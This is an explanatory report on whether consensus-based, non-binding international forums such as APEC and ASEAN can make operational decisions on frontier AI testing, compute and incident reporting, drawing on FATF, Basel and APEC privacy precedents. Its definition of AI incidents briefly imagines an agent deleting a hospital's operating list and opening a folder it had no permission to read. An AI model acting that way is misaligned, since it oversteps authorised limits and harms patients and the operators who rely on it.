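# Can consensus-based, non-military international forums govern frontier AI?

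## What are these forums, and what is an operational decision?

Several international forums discuss advanced artificial intelligence (AI) but cannot compel their members. One is Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 economies around the Pacific, including the United States and China, whose leaders meet once a year and issue a declaration. Another is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Both act only when no member objects, and most of their work on AI concerns trade, growth and public services rather than weapons. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network") is a newer, more technical group of government bodies that test AI models.

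Forums like these are good at agreeing on principles, but it is much less clear whether they can make practical decisions about the strongest AI systems, such as who tests a new model, what happens to the computing power behind it, or who tells whom when a system goes wrong. The alternatives are the United Nations, where every state has a seat, and smaller arrangements that the United States or China makes or leads with partners it chooses.

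### What there is to govern

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and draft contracts, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. Because the most capable models keep changing, a rule with a fixed technical threshold soon becomes outdated. Governments also don't agree on which models count as frontier AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an American executive order of June 2026 that sets up a secret process for designating "covered frontier models". A foreign government that wanted to match its own list to the American one would therefore have to guess.

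An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Evaluators pick a question, choose or build a set of tasks, run the model on them and score the output. Each of these choices can change the result. Testers who spend a week trying to get the best performance from a model (called capability elicitation) may find abilities that a one-hour run misses, so two governments can test the same model and disagree about it in good faith.

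The government bodies that run such tests are called AI institutes. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network has ten members, and its first guidance document addresses the comparability problem. It covers which settings to hold constant, how to score and what to log. An institute still needs someone to give it access to the model. Tanner and colleagues note that CAISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Those agreements are between one government and individual companies, and no international forum is a party to them.

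Compute is the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. A data centre is a large building that needs a lot of power and stands on some country's territory. This makes compute easier for a government to count than software, such as a model that anyone with the right file can copy onto a drive. It also gives the government reasons to guard compute.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits. For example, it is an incident if an AI agent that manages a hospital's timetable deletes the week's operating list. If a nurse spots the command and cancels it in time, it is a near miss, an event that almost became an incident. Acting outside authorised limits counts even when it causes no harm, because other operators of the same model would want to know, for instance, that an agent had opened a folder it had no permission to read.

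### Consensus, non-binding texts and civilian scope

Under consensus, a proposal passes if no member formally objects. In a forum with 21 members, such as APEC, a proposal to share incident reports could pass with five members keen and sixteen indifferent, but one objection from any member would stop it. Unanimity is stricter and would require 21 yes votes, while majority voting would require only eleven, even if the other ten members objected. In *How we work*, APEC promises equal weight to the views of all members, so on paper Papua New Guinea can block a text as easily as China can.

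A non-binding text creates no legal duty. APEC's *Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts the organisation with the World Trade Organization, whose members take on treaty obligations while APEC's take on none. Whether a forum works by consensus is a separate matter from whether its decisions bind. The World Trade Organization also works by consensus, and its agreements are binding, while the UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, and most of them bind nobody. In a brochure, APEC (2019) argued that the absence of legal commitments lets members raise topics that would be hard to tackle in a more formal setting. That is plausible for a first conversation about incidents, but it gives no assurance that anyone will still be sending reports a year later.

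A forum has civilian scope if its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The same APEC brochure uses the slogan "Economics, not politics". APEC's members call themselves economies rather than states, and Hong Kong and Chinese Taipei take part alongside China on that basis.

Civilian and military uses of frontier AI are hard to separate, because a model that can find security holes in a bank's software can also find them in a foreign army's. In the United States, the June 2026 order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before releasing it. Tanner and colleagues report that the order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in the lead, while the standards institute that houses CAISI is only consulted. A civilian forum that asks Washington about the newest American models may therefore be asking for information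 held by an intelligence agency.

### A scale for decisions

An operational decision specifies who does what by when, which a statement of principle does not. A forum that has moved beyond statements of principle may still be far from creating a duty that anyone enforces. The five-step scale below covers this range. It was made for this comparison, and no forum uses it. All the examples are invented.

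1. Shared statement: ministers declare that AI incidents matter and that governments should learn from them.
2. Common guidance: the forum publishes a template for incident reports, with fields for the model, the harm and the suspected cause. Any member may use it.
3. Joint activity by volunteers: six members agree to swap reports on that template for a year, starting in March. The rest stay out.
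4. Standing procedure with named duties and deadlines: every member names a contact office, which must send a report to the secretariat within 72 hours of learning of an incident. The secretariat must pass it on within a day.
5. Decision with a cost for those who ignore it: a member that fails to report within 72 hours loses access to everyone else's reports until it complies.

Declarations and templates leave every member free to do nothing. The six volunteers have made an operational decision, but only for themselves. This is an opt-in arrangement, a scheme that willing members start inside a consensus forum while the others stay out. The standing procedure covers every member, but if one misses the deadline, the secretariat can only send a reminder. Only the fifth example gives a reluctant government a selfish reason to file.

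The scale does not measure legal force. A non-binding forum could in principle reach the top step, because its secretariat can stop forwarding the others' reports to a member whose own report is late without needing a court or a treaty. A treaty whose parties only undertake to "promote cooperation" belongs at the bottom, even though it is legally binding.

One could object that the scale has the wrong thing at the top. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, studied 327 official documents on AI from APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20, dated 2015 to 2024. They argue that a rule's effect matters more than its form, and that training and peer support in these forums serve the purpose that sanctions serve elsewhere. On that view, a template that every member has learned to use should rank above a 72-hour deadline that half of them miss.

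They have a point, and the scale ranks how firm a decision is, not how much good it does. But official documents record what a forum announced and are poor evidence of what its members then did. The ten themes that Turobov and colleagues find in all four forums include the digital economy, gender equality, education and climate policy, but not model testing, compute or incident reporting. The nearest theme is a broad heading, "transformative AI". Peer support may work well for digital skills and still fail when a forum asks a member for an awkward report about a national champion's newest model.

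### The bodies compared

APEC is the forum on this list that has both leading AI powers as members and an office of its own. An undated APEC page, some of whose other figures are old, lists around 60 staff, about 17 of them diplomats on loan from member economies. Central funding is $5 million a year, according to a more recent APEC account. By comparison, the State Department has advertised funding for Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, and a single agreement under it could be worth as much as $50 million, according to Tanner and colleagues. APEC's staff and central funding are enough to keep meetings and small projects going, but not to run a laboratory for frontier models.

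Other groups have even less institutional structure. The Global Summitry Project's *APEC Summit* notes that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies in which the European Union also takes part, has no permanent secretariat. Each year a new host takes over the G7's agenda. The UN General Assembly set up the much larger Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and all 193 member states had a seat at its first session in Geneva in July 2026. A second session follows in New York in May 2027, but the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues convened were worried about this.

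ASEAN's charter has the force of a treaty, but Turobov and colleagues describe ASEAN's approach to AI as one of voluntary standards. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich countries, can adopt decisions that bind its members, but it issued its AI Principles as a non-binding recommendation. The dialogue on AI between the American and Chinese governments has only two participants, so any joint decision requires both to agree.

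The newest body is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. It is the only one here that governments founded by treaty specifically for AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries, including Brunei and Vietnam, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Indonesia and Laos had already joined, so at least four ASEAN members now belong to the Chinese-led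 body, and its founders overlap with the members of the older forums.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that there were 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, and described the organisation as still in preparation, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). It is uncertain whether the agreement is in force yet. A Russian news item, Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, gives 26 November 2026 as the effective date of both Russia's acceptance and the agreement itself.

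| Body | Members | Do the US and China both belong? | Decision rule | Legal force | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEC | 21 economies | Yes | Consensus | Non-binding | Secretariat in Singapore; APEC counts around 60 people |
| ASEAN | 11 Southeast Asian states | Neither does | Consensus | The charter binds; AI guidance does not | Secretariat in Jakarta |
| The Network | 9 countries and the EU | US only | AISI names none | Non-binding guidance | AISI mentions none |
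| G7 | 7 countries; the EU takes part | US only | Consensus in practice | Non-binding declarations | None |
| OECD | About 40 countries | US only | Mutual agreement; a member may abstain | Decisions bind; recommendations, including the AI Principles, do not | Secretariat in Paris |
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 states | Yes | Discussion under two co-chairs | Non-binding | Relies on UN staff |
| US-China dialogue | 2 governments | Yes | Both must agree | Political, unless the two sign a treaty | Each side's own officials |
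| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | China does; reports of the signings do not name the US | The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives none | Treaty, for states that ratify it | Still setting up in Shanghai |

Membership matters so much because the technology is concentrated in two countries. The UN's scientific panel on AI, cited by Tanner and colleagues, estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. By that count, a forum without the United States covers at most a quarter of this capacity. A forum without China could cover up to 85%, but it would have no say over the models Chinese developers build with the rest, and an incident with one of those models could affect other countries.

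APEC and the UN dialogue include both leading AI powers. The Network and the G7 include only one, as the World AI Cooperation Organization also appears to, and ASEAN includes neither. A forum with both powers can act only on what neither opposes, and the forums that can act more freely often lack one of them.

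## How does consensus work, and when does it block a decision?

Consensus forums seldom vote. The chair, usually that year's host, circulates a draft, and officials from every member go through it line by line. Suppose the draft reads, "Members will report serious AI incidents to the secretariat within 72 hours." A delegate who dislikes the deadline asks for square brackets around "within 72 hours". Brackets mark words that at least one member has not accepted. Another delegate proposes "within 30 days", which goes into brackets beside the first version, so a contested draft usually gets longer at first.

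Officials then try to remove the brackets. They settle what they can and pass the rest up to senior officials, ministers and, if necessary, leaders. When few disputes remain, many diplomatic bodies use a silence procedure. The chair sends out the text with a deadline and adopts it if nobody has objected by then. This makes adoption more likely, because a lukewarm government must identify itself and object in writing to stop it.

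If a member objects, the chair can reopen the talks and weaken the disputed sentence until the objection goes away, delete the sentence and keep the rest, or withdraw the whole text. Weakened sentences use recognisable wording. In a sentence on digital policy in their 2025 declaration, for example, the leaders of APEC (2025) "encourage" members to enhance "voluntary information sharing" and add "as appropriate", so a government that shares nothing still complies fully.

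China, which hosted APEC's November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, wanted consensus by the evening before the leaders met, but there was still none when Taiwan's delegation briefed reporters, according to UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). The delegation said the disputes were mainly about concepts, names and terms, including "AI" and "SI" (short for superintelligence), and that APEC's talks can go to the last minute in any year.

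### APEC's disputes of 2018 and 2025

APEC's leaders failed to agree on a joint statement at their November 2018 summit in Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea. DW's *APEC leaders fail to agree on joint statement* (2018) calls this the first such failure in the forum's 29 years. Accounts of the cause differ. Lawfare traces it to a clash between the United States and China over one sentence in the draft: "We agreed to fight protectionism including all unfair trade practices." In Gulf Times' *Apec meet fails to issue joint statement*, an unnamed American official says China objected to the pledge and the 20 other members endorsed it. The chair, Papua New Guinea's prime minister Peter O'Neill, instead cited a dispute over mentioning the World Trade Organization. The Tribune reported that when journalists asked him who could not agree, he pointed to "the two big giants in the room".

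The American official had an obvious interest in presenting China as isolated, and O'Neill's own text gives some reason to doubt the count of 20 to one. O'Neill issued a chair's statement, which a chair can publish without anyone's consent and which commits nobody. In *The Chair’s Era Kone Statement* (2018), he wrote that "a small number" of economies had alternative or additional views on three of its 29 paragraphs, one on APEC's trade goals and two on the WTO. The statement omits the sentence about unfair practices, so dropping that sentence had not been enough to reach consensus. The failure didn't stop all of APEC's work, since O'Neill also endorsed a plan for the digital economy and told officials to start on it in 2019.

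APEC leaders did agree in Gyeongju, South Korea, in 2025, but on less than they had a year earlier. In 2024 they had affirmed support for the "rules-based multilateral trading system, with the WTO at its core", according to Jiji Press' *APEC Leaders Adopt Declaration without WTO Reference* (2025). The Gyeongju Declaration mentions neither the WTO nor multilateralism. Instead, the leaders "note the various discussions on the current state and future of global trade". The words "free trade" appear only in the name of a regional free trade area that APEC has discussed for about twenty years.

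According to Financial News' *‘Gyeongju Declaration’ Omits Multilateral Free Trade Language* (2025), negotiators finished the declaration six hours before South Korea's president announced it. The newspaper reports that major countries, including the United States and China, were hard to reconcile, and links this to President Trump's preference for tariffs over WTO principles. Analysts quoted in Gulf Daily News also saw Washington's views in the declaration, although Trump had left before the summit began. The compromise was to leave the WTO to the foreign and trade ministers, who recognised the importance of reforming it, according to APEC's summary (2025).

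APEC has long handled disagreements by moving them into a separate document. In May 2018 the trade ministers issued a joint statement, and their chair covered the multilateral trading system in a separate one under his own name (APEC, 2018). In 2023 the United States, as host, did the same with the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apec ends with commitment on trade, climate change; differences on Middle East*. This lets members issue a joint statement, but it would do little for an incident-reporting scheme, because a chair who records that most members favour a 72-hour deadline still can't make the other members' officials send the reports.

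The 2025 wording also proved hard to reverse. Jiji Press' *APEC Leaders Omit WTO Role in Declaration for 2nd Straight Year* reports that the leaders left out the WTO again at Shenzhen. The Chinese hosts chose to call the Shenzhen text an "Outlook" rather than a "Declaration", according to a Reuters report relayed by UDN.

### What a veto costs

A simple calculation suggests that large consensus forums would almost never agree. If each member independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a proposal, a forum of n members passes it with probability 0.95ⁿ. The middle column below shows this probability, and the last column shows the probability if drafters weaken the proposal until each member's chance of objecting falls to 0.5%.

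| Members | Chance of passing if each accepts with probability 0.95 | Chance of passing if each accepts with probability 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (such as the US-China dialogue) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10 (such as the Network) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 21 (APEC) | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 193 (the United Nations) | 0.00005 | 0.38 |

APEC's leaders agreed far more often than the middle column would imply. The Port Moresby summit was their 26th, and they had agreed on a statement at each of the previous 25. If each text had had about a one-in-three chance of agreement, the probability of 25 in a row would have been less than one in a hundred billion, even allowing for APEC's smaller membership in the early years.

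The calculation misleads for several reasons. Objections are not independent, because a small economy with no AI developer of its own may wait to see what Washington, Beijing or Tokyo does. If all 21 members followed one of two leaders, the chance of passing would be the two-member figure of 0.90. Members also trade concessions, so a government may accept a sentence it dislikes in return for one it wants. And the drafters keep weakening the proposal until it passes, which raises its chance from 0.34 to 0.90 but leaves it with less content. The number of declarations a forum adopts is therefore a poor measure of how badly the veto has hurt it.

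Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, stated this as a general rule in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic, calling it the law of the least ambitious program. Hovi and Sprinz quote its conclusion in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*: "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Underdal assumed that a decision needs the consent of every significant party, that governments weigh the consequences of each option, and that each cares only about its own gains. The law also assumes that they judge the measure on its own merits, without trading favours for support. If one member would accept a 72-hour deadline, another a 30-day deadline and a third only a promise to "share experience", the forum will adopt only the promise.

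In 1998 Underdal added that only pivotal parties, those that an agreement cannot do without, have a veto in practice. APEC's rules give every member an equal veto, but if Papua New Guinea blocked a scheme for testing frontier AI models, the others could set it up outside APEC and lose almost nothing. A scheme without the United States would lack most of the models worth testing.

Hovi and Sprinz found several cases where the law fails. It assumes that if talks fail, each government goes back to acting alone. Often the alternative is an existing arrangement, and then the veto protects that arrangement. Their example is the UN economic sanctions on Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could have blocked the sanctions at first, and any of them could later block their removal. Similarly, if a forum adopted a 72-hour reporting procedure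 with no end date, the member that most favored it could block its repeal. If the procedure had an expiry date, a reluctant member could end it by blocking renewal. The veto also offers less protection in a non-binding forum, where a government that cannot repeal a procedure can stop following it.

Consensus can also preserve an outdated rule. Hovi and Sprinz describe the "joint decision trap", a term from the German scholar Fritz Scharpf, in which circumstances change but a policy stays in place as long as a single member prefers it. For example, an incident form designed for chatbots could stay in use even when it no longer suits most serious incidents because they involve autonomous agents.

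The order in which a chair puts options to the members can matter as much as their preferences. Suppose some members want a 72-hour deadline and the rest want 30 days, but everyone prefers either one to no deadline. If the chair proposes 72 hours first, the members who want 30 days can veto it, knowing that the others will then accept 30 days rather than nothing. If the chair proposes 30 days first, the members who want 72 hours can veto that, and 72 hours wins. The most ambitious option can therefore pass under unanimity. This holds only if neither group can credibly threaten to walk away, but governments with national champions to protect often can.

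An isolated objector sometimes gives in. In the 1980s Britain resisted a European directive on pollution from large power plants. Other governments won over Britain's allies with compensation, and Britain, left alone, conceded. Members of the European Community could offer each other concessions on many other issues and would be bargaining together for years to come, whereas APEC members have less to offer each other.

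Allowing majority voting might not solve the problem, because governments often seem to prefer not to outvote one another even where the rules let them. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of international environmental agreements in which the formal rules call for unanimity or consensus in 47% of the cases, but negotiators decide that way in 79%. And even if a majority of APEC members voted for access to American models, they would still need the Americans to provide it.

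George Tsebelis, who studied national governments, defines a veto player as an actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), he argues that change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their positions, and more united internally. But an extra veto player doesn't always make change harder, because one whose position lies between those of two existing members may well accept anything they both accept. The distance between the US and Chinese positions could therefore constrain APEC more than the other 19 members combined.

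### Why governments choose texts that do not bind

Choosing a treaty gives more domestic actors the power to block an agreement. An American president who signs one normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, while a leaders' declaration needs no ratification. Charles Lipson's 1991 article *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* gives this as one reason for the popularity of agreements without legal force, which international lawyers call soft law. Governments can also conclude them quickly, change them when circumstances change, and avoid a solemn public pledge that they may later regret.

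Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), call an agreement hard to the extent that it creates a legal obligation, states precisely what the parties must do, and gives someone else the authority to interpret and apply it. An agreement can be hard on one of these dimensions and soft on another. Softness lowers "sovereignty costs", their term for the loss of control that a government accepts by joining. It also lets governments learn about a problem before they commit themselves, which is attractive when nobody knows what next year's AI models will do. Joining is less risky because a member can leave without breaking the law, but its partners cannot count on it to stay.

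For operational decisions, precision matters more than legal obligation. "Each institute will send its test results to the others by 1 March" is precise even if no court could enforce it. The argument for soft law is that giving up the legal duty lets a forum keep sentences like this. But consensus drafting often removes the date and the firm verb too, which leaves a text that is both non-binding and vague. Governments can also fall out over a non-binding text, as the leaders did at Port Moresby, probably because each side expected the other to quote it in later trade disputes.

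### Ways round a veto

APEC's main tool is the pathfinder initiative, an opt-in arrangement that its leaders endorsed in Shanghai in 2001. Economies not ready at the start may join later. The economist Andrew Elek warned at the time that the founders must take account of other economies' interests and encourage them to join. In *Pathfinder initiatives and APEC guiding principles for facilitation*, he thought that this would benefit old and new participants alike.

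APEC's *Updated Guidelines for Pathfinder Initiatives* (2017) allow one economy with two partners to propose an "interim pathfinder" in the trade and investment committee or a suitable working group, and the three can then start implementing it. The committee or group reviews it every year. To become a full pathfinder, it must normally spend a year at the interim stage and then have the support of more than a quarter of the members, or at least six of 21. It can skip the wait if half the members, or eleven, agree to take part. Senior officials make the final decision, and they may end a pathfinder that still has fewer than half the members after four years.

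The rules also require the remaining economies to "support the launch" of a full pathfinder that starts with a quarter of the members. A hostile member therefore doesn't have to join the scheme, but it can still refuse to let the others use APEC's name. An interim pathfinder is more promising because it doesn't need approval from senior officials. Japan, South Korea and Singapore, for example, could use one to begin exchanging incident reports.

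Sponsors of a full pathfinder must explain how it serves a goal that leaders or ministers have already set. In the US Trade Representative's *Pathfinder Digital Trade Building Blocks*, the sponsors cite APEC's 2017 roadmap on the digital economy. Even a diluted sentence in a leaders' declaration can therefore help a smaller group justify a project later.

At least ten economies, including China, Canada and Chile, voluntarily joined an APEC pathfinder on helping small firms, farmers, women and young people to trade. *Pathfinder on Inclusive Trade Initiative* (2017) sets out a plan for workshops and policy dialogues in 2018, followed by recommendations to ministers in 2019. The economies work together, but the result is advice. Some pathfinders have gone further, most notably the one that led to the Cross-Border Privacy Rules.

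ASEAN's equivalent is the "ASEAN minus X" formula, under which all members accept a commitment and those that are not ready carry it out later. Article 21 of the ASEAN Charter allows the formula only for economic commitments and only by consensus, so any member can block its use. A 2003 protocol on trade in services uses the formula to let two or more members open a service sector to each other first, while the others join when they are ready. A group that wanted to test AI models under this formula would have to persuade every member that testing is an economic commitment.

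Delegation to a technical body works when members agree on a mandate and regard the details as a matter for specialists. APEC's trade and investment committee revised and adopted the pathfinder rules itself at a meeting in 2007, so leaders did not have to debate the thresholds at a summit. Specialised texts can also get through when general ones fail. On 15 November 2018, three days before the leaders failed to agree in Port Moresby, all 21 economies adopted guidelines on infrastructure investment. Under the guidelines, investors should consider whether the recipient can repay. China accepted them even though observers saw them as a veiled answer to its lending abroad, as The Japan Times (2018) reported. The ministers' general statement of the same date was issued only in the chair's name, with five paragraphs in dispute (APEC, 2018).

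Technical bodies usually work by consensus too, so delegating decisions to them helps only as long as their members keep politics out. Specialists might still be left to decide how to score a test of a model's coding ability, but probably not which company's unreleased model to test.

The last method avoids collective approval. Each member writes its own plan towards a common goal, and the others comment on it. APEC used this method for the Bogor Goals, its 1994 promise of free and open trade by 2010 for industrialised members and by 2020 for the rest. Each economy filed an Individual Action Plan, and in the 2000s teams of officials and outside experts reviewed the plans. In the joint statement from APEC (2013), ministers told officials to use the plans for a 2014 progress review.

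The method needs a shared goal, a date and reports that others can compare. No member can veto or improve another's plan. If the method were applied to AI incidents, a keen government could set up a reporting office with a 72-hour deadline, while a reluctant one could file a plan only to hold a workshop.

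## Have consensus bodies in other fields made operational decisions?

Under an individual action plan, each government sets its own timetable. Finance officials have gone much further in bodies that also decide by consensus and lack the force of law. One of these bodies can drive investors away from a country by publicly naming it, even if the country is not a member.

### How FATF puts a country on its grey list

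The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its 40 recommendations to governments, such as requiring banks to check who their customers are, are not backed by a treaty. *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)*, a legal commentary, describes even the document that defined FATF's tasks in those years as formally non-binding.

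FATF publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Countries on the grey list have promised to fix theirs and must report on their progress. The black list is for the worst cases, and FATF can ask other countries to take countermeasures against them. In February 2026, FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to the grey list (FATF, 2026). In June, it removed Algeria and Namibia after they completed their action plans (FATF, 2026).

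A listing normally starts with a peer review and ends at the plenary, the meeting of all 40 members. The steps below follow FATF's October 2024 procedures, which it has since amended.

1. Experts from other countries visit and rate the country on the 40 recommendations and on 11 measures of how well its system works in practice.
2. Poor ratings send the country to a committee called the International Co-operation Review Group. Failing marks on 15 recommendations are enough, and so are "low" marks on six of the 11 measures. A member can also nominate a country directly.
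3. The committee gives priority to FATF members, rich countries and countries with more than $10 billion in cash and deposits. The country usually gets 12 months to fix its problems.
4. A joint group of experts from FATF and its regional partner bodies checks the results. If they agree that the country has largely fixed the problems, they propose its release. If they can't agree on that, they write a new plan with deadlines.
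5. The country's government commits itself to the plan, the plenary adopts it, and FATF publishes the country's name.

The fourth step reverses the usual effect of a veto. A country needs a consensus in the joint group to leave review, so its friends there cannot free it by objecting. The plenary also needs a consensus to change a proposal the joint group has agreed on. Hovi and Sprinz pointed out that a veto protects whatever happens when talks fail, and under FATF's procedures that is often more review. The last step is still vulnerable to a veto, since an earlier FATF draft of the procedures requires plenary consensus for every public statement.

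According to a leaflet from Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025), the FATF plenary decides every listing and delisting by consensus. In practice, one objector is not enough to stop a listing. When the United States sought to return Pakistan to the grey list in February 2018, China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia were at first opposed. Law360 (2018) reported that the motion could not pass without two of the three. The United States then won over China and Saudi Arabia, and Turkey could not block the listing alone. An official told Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that the Chinese and the Saudis had stayed silent the second time. Pakistan later avoided the black list with the support of three members, according to Dawn's *Pakistan thwarts India’s FATF blacklist move but danger still lurks*. It therefore seems to take two or three objectors, perhaps four, out of 40 members to stop a listing.

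FATF's members no longer treat a lone objection as a veto, so its consensus rule is looser than APEC's. Someone who cites FATF as proof that consensus bodies can act should mention this difference.

### What a listing costs

FATF cannot fine anyone. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, attributes its influence to banks and investors, who may treat a listing as a sign of risk and put their money elsewhere. Banks also face higher costs, because customers in a listed country need more checks and some aren't worth the expense.

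*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates the damage using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 economies, most of them emerging or developing. Many other things also affect capital flows, such as American interest rates, economic growth and credit ratings, and researchers disagree about which to control for. Kida and Paetzold chose their controls with the lasso, a machine-learning method that starts from a long list of possible explanations and drops those that add little. With these controls, they estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows each fell by between 2.9% and 3.6% of GDP, but these were estimated separately and don't add up to the total.

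These are shares of quarterly GDP. For an economy that produces $100 billion a year, or about $25 billion a quarter, the estimate means inflows are $1.9 billion lower that quarter. Inflows also tended to recover after the initial fall, which Kida and Paetzold attribute to investors overreacting while they were unsure what the listing meant.

The size of the effect is in doubt. Kida and Paetzold list earlier studies with weak results, including one of 38 tax havens that found little systematic effect. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, gives a much smaller range of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million in the same imaginary economy. It combines another machine-learning method with a comparison of flows just before and just after FATF's announcements. That comparison can miss part of the damage, since firms may pull out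 during the evaluation. But banks can buy detailed reports on individual clients from private companies, so a country's listing may add little to what they know.

A finance minister who expects FATF's listing to do large harm has a reason to change the law, even if the actual harm is small. The listing reaches step 5 of the decision scale because a government can expect harm if it ignores its plan.

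However, the burden of being listed falls mostly on countries with little influence in FATF. FATF has listed some of its own members, including Turkey and Argentina, but none of the 65 jurisdictions it listed between 2010 and 2020 belonged to the G7. During a review of the rules that began in 2019, some members proposed a stricter threshold that would have put more FATF members under review, but others reportedly blocked it. Consensus did not stop FATF from acting against Pakistan, but it seems to have let members block measures that threatened their own interests.

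### Basel: deadlines and published marks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors. It is best known for its rules on capital, the money from shareholders that a bank must have available to absorb losses. According to its *Policy development* page, the Committee takes decisions by consensus and they have no legal force, though it expects members to implement them fully and on time. Each member has to write the standards into its own law or regulations.

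The Basel Committee then checks whether its members have adopted the standards. Its assessment programme has two parts. The first tracks whether each member has adopted the standards by the agreed date, using information that the member supplies. In the second, assessors compare the member's domestic rules with the agreed text and judge how much any differences matter. The Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* also provides for a separate review team. The Committee publishes a report on each jurisdiction, so a bank's investors and foreign regulators can read where its home country's rules fall short of the standards.

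Countries outside the Basel Committee also adopt its standards. A government that wants its banks to do business abroad has a reason to use rules that foreign supervisors recognise. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, a study published by Cambridge University Press, calls the Committee a synonym for powerful informal law, even though it isn't an international organisation and its charter isn't a treaty.

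*Basel Committee at 50*, an article from the Indian economic research institute NCAER, reports that some jurisdictions found the assessments too mechanical and that banks resisted the extra burden. Assessors also discovered that some of the Committee's standards were ambiguous. That was useful, because a standard can look clear until several countries try to apply it. The same would probably be true of guidance on testing AI models.

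Basel belongs at step 4, since members have named duties, deadlines and a standing procedure for checking compliance. It partly reaches step 5 when investors or foreign supervisors react to a bad report. A member can still stop taking part in the process. The Basel Committee's summary leaves out Russia because Russia's status has not been updated since September 2021, according to a note on the committee's website.

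### APEC's privacy scheme and its exit from APEC

The Cross-Border Privacy Rules are APEC's best example of a practical opt-in arrangement. A company that moves customer records from Tokyo to Singapore has to deal with two privacy laws. Under the scheme, it can apply to an approved certifier, known as an accountability agent, which checks the company's policies against a common set of requirements and certifies the company if it passes. If the company later breaks its promises, its home privacy regulator can act.

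Companies can apply only if their economy has joined. The scheme started in 2011, and by 2022 only nine of APEC's 21 economies had joined, according to *From Regional to Global* (2022) by BBB National Programs, an American organisation that certifies companies under the scheme. The nine were Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Chinese Taipei and the United States. According to the same paper, all 21 economies had endorsed the rules and an intention to join, but 12 still had not joined after 11 years.

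In 2022 seven of the nine, all except Australia and Mexico, set up a separate body, the Global CBPR Forum. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Declaration* describes the seven as current participants in the APEC system who consider trusted data flows indispensable to companies of every kind. Outside APEC, the new body could admit members from anywhere, and economies that had never joined the scheme no longer had a say over its rules.

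The Forum has used both freedoms. It launched its own certifications in 2025 and announced new requirements on children's data, sensitive information and the reporting of data breaches (Global CBPR Forum, 2025). The Dubai International Financial Centre, which would probably not have been eligible for a Pacific forum, became a full member the same year, bringing the total to ten members and four associates (Global CBPR Forum, *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Forum Fall Workshop 2025*, 2025). Growth is still slow. The Global CBPR Forum's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) lists more certified organisations, more jurisdictions and firmer funding for the Forum's operations among its goals for the year.

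Within APEC the scheme stood at step 3, joint activity by volunteers. Certified companies have firm duties, but no economy had to join, and those that stayed out lost little. The scheme's move out of APEC is a discouraging precedent for AI. The privacy group gave up nothing by leaving, because China had never taken part. A group formed to share reports of AI incidents would want both the United States and China, and the main reason to start it in APEC is that both are members.

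### Chiang Mai: a fund that nobody has used

The Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralisation is an emergency fund for ASEAN, China, Japan and South Korea. A member short of dollars can swap its own currency for them and reverse the trade later. The pool is worth $240 billion and is governed by a single contract among the members, according to the Philippine central bank's *Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralization FAQ*. This contract gives the fund more legal force than the other three cases.

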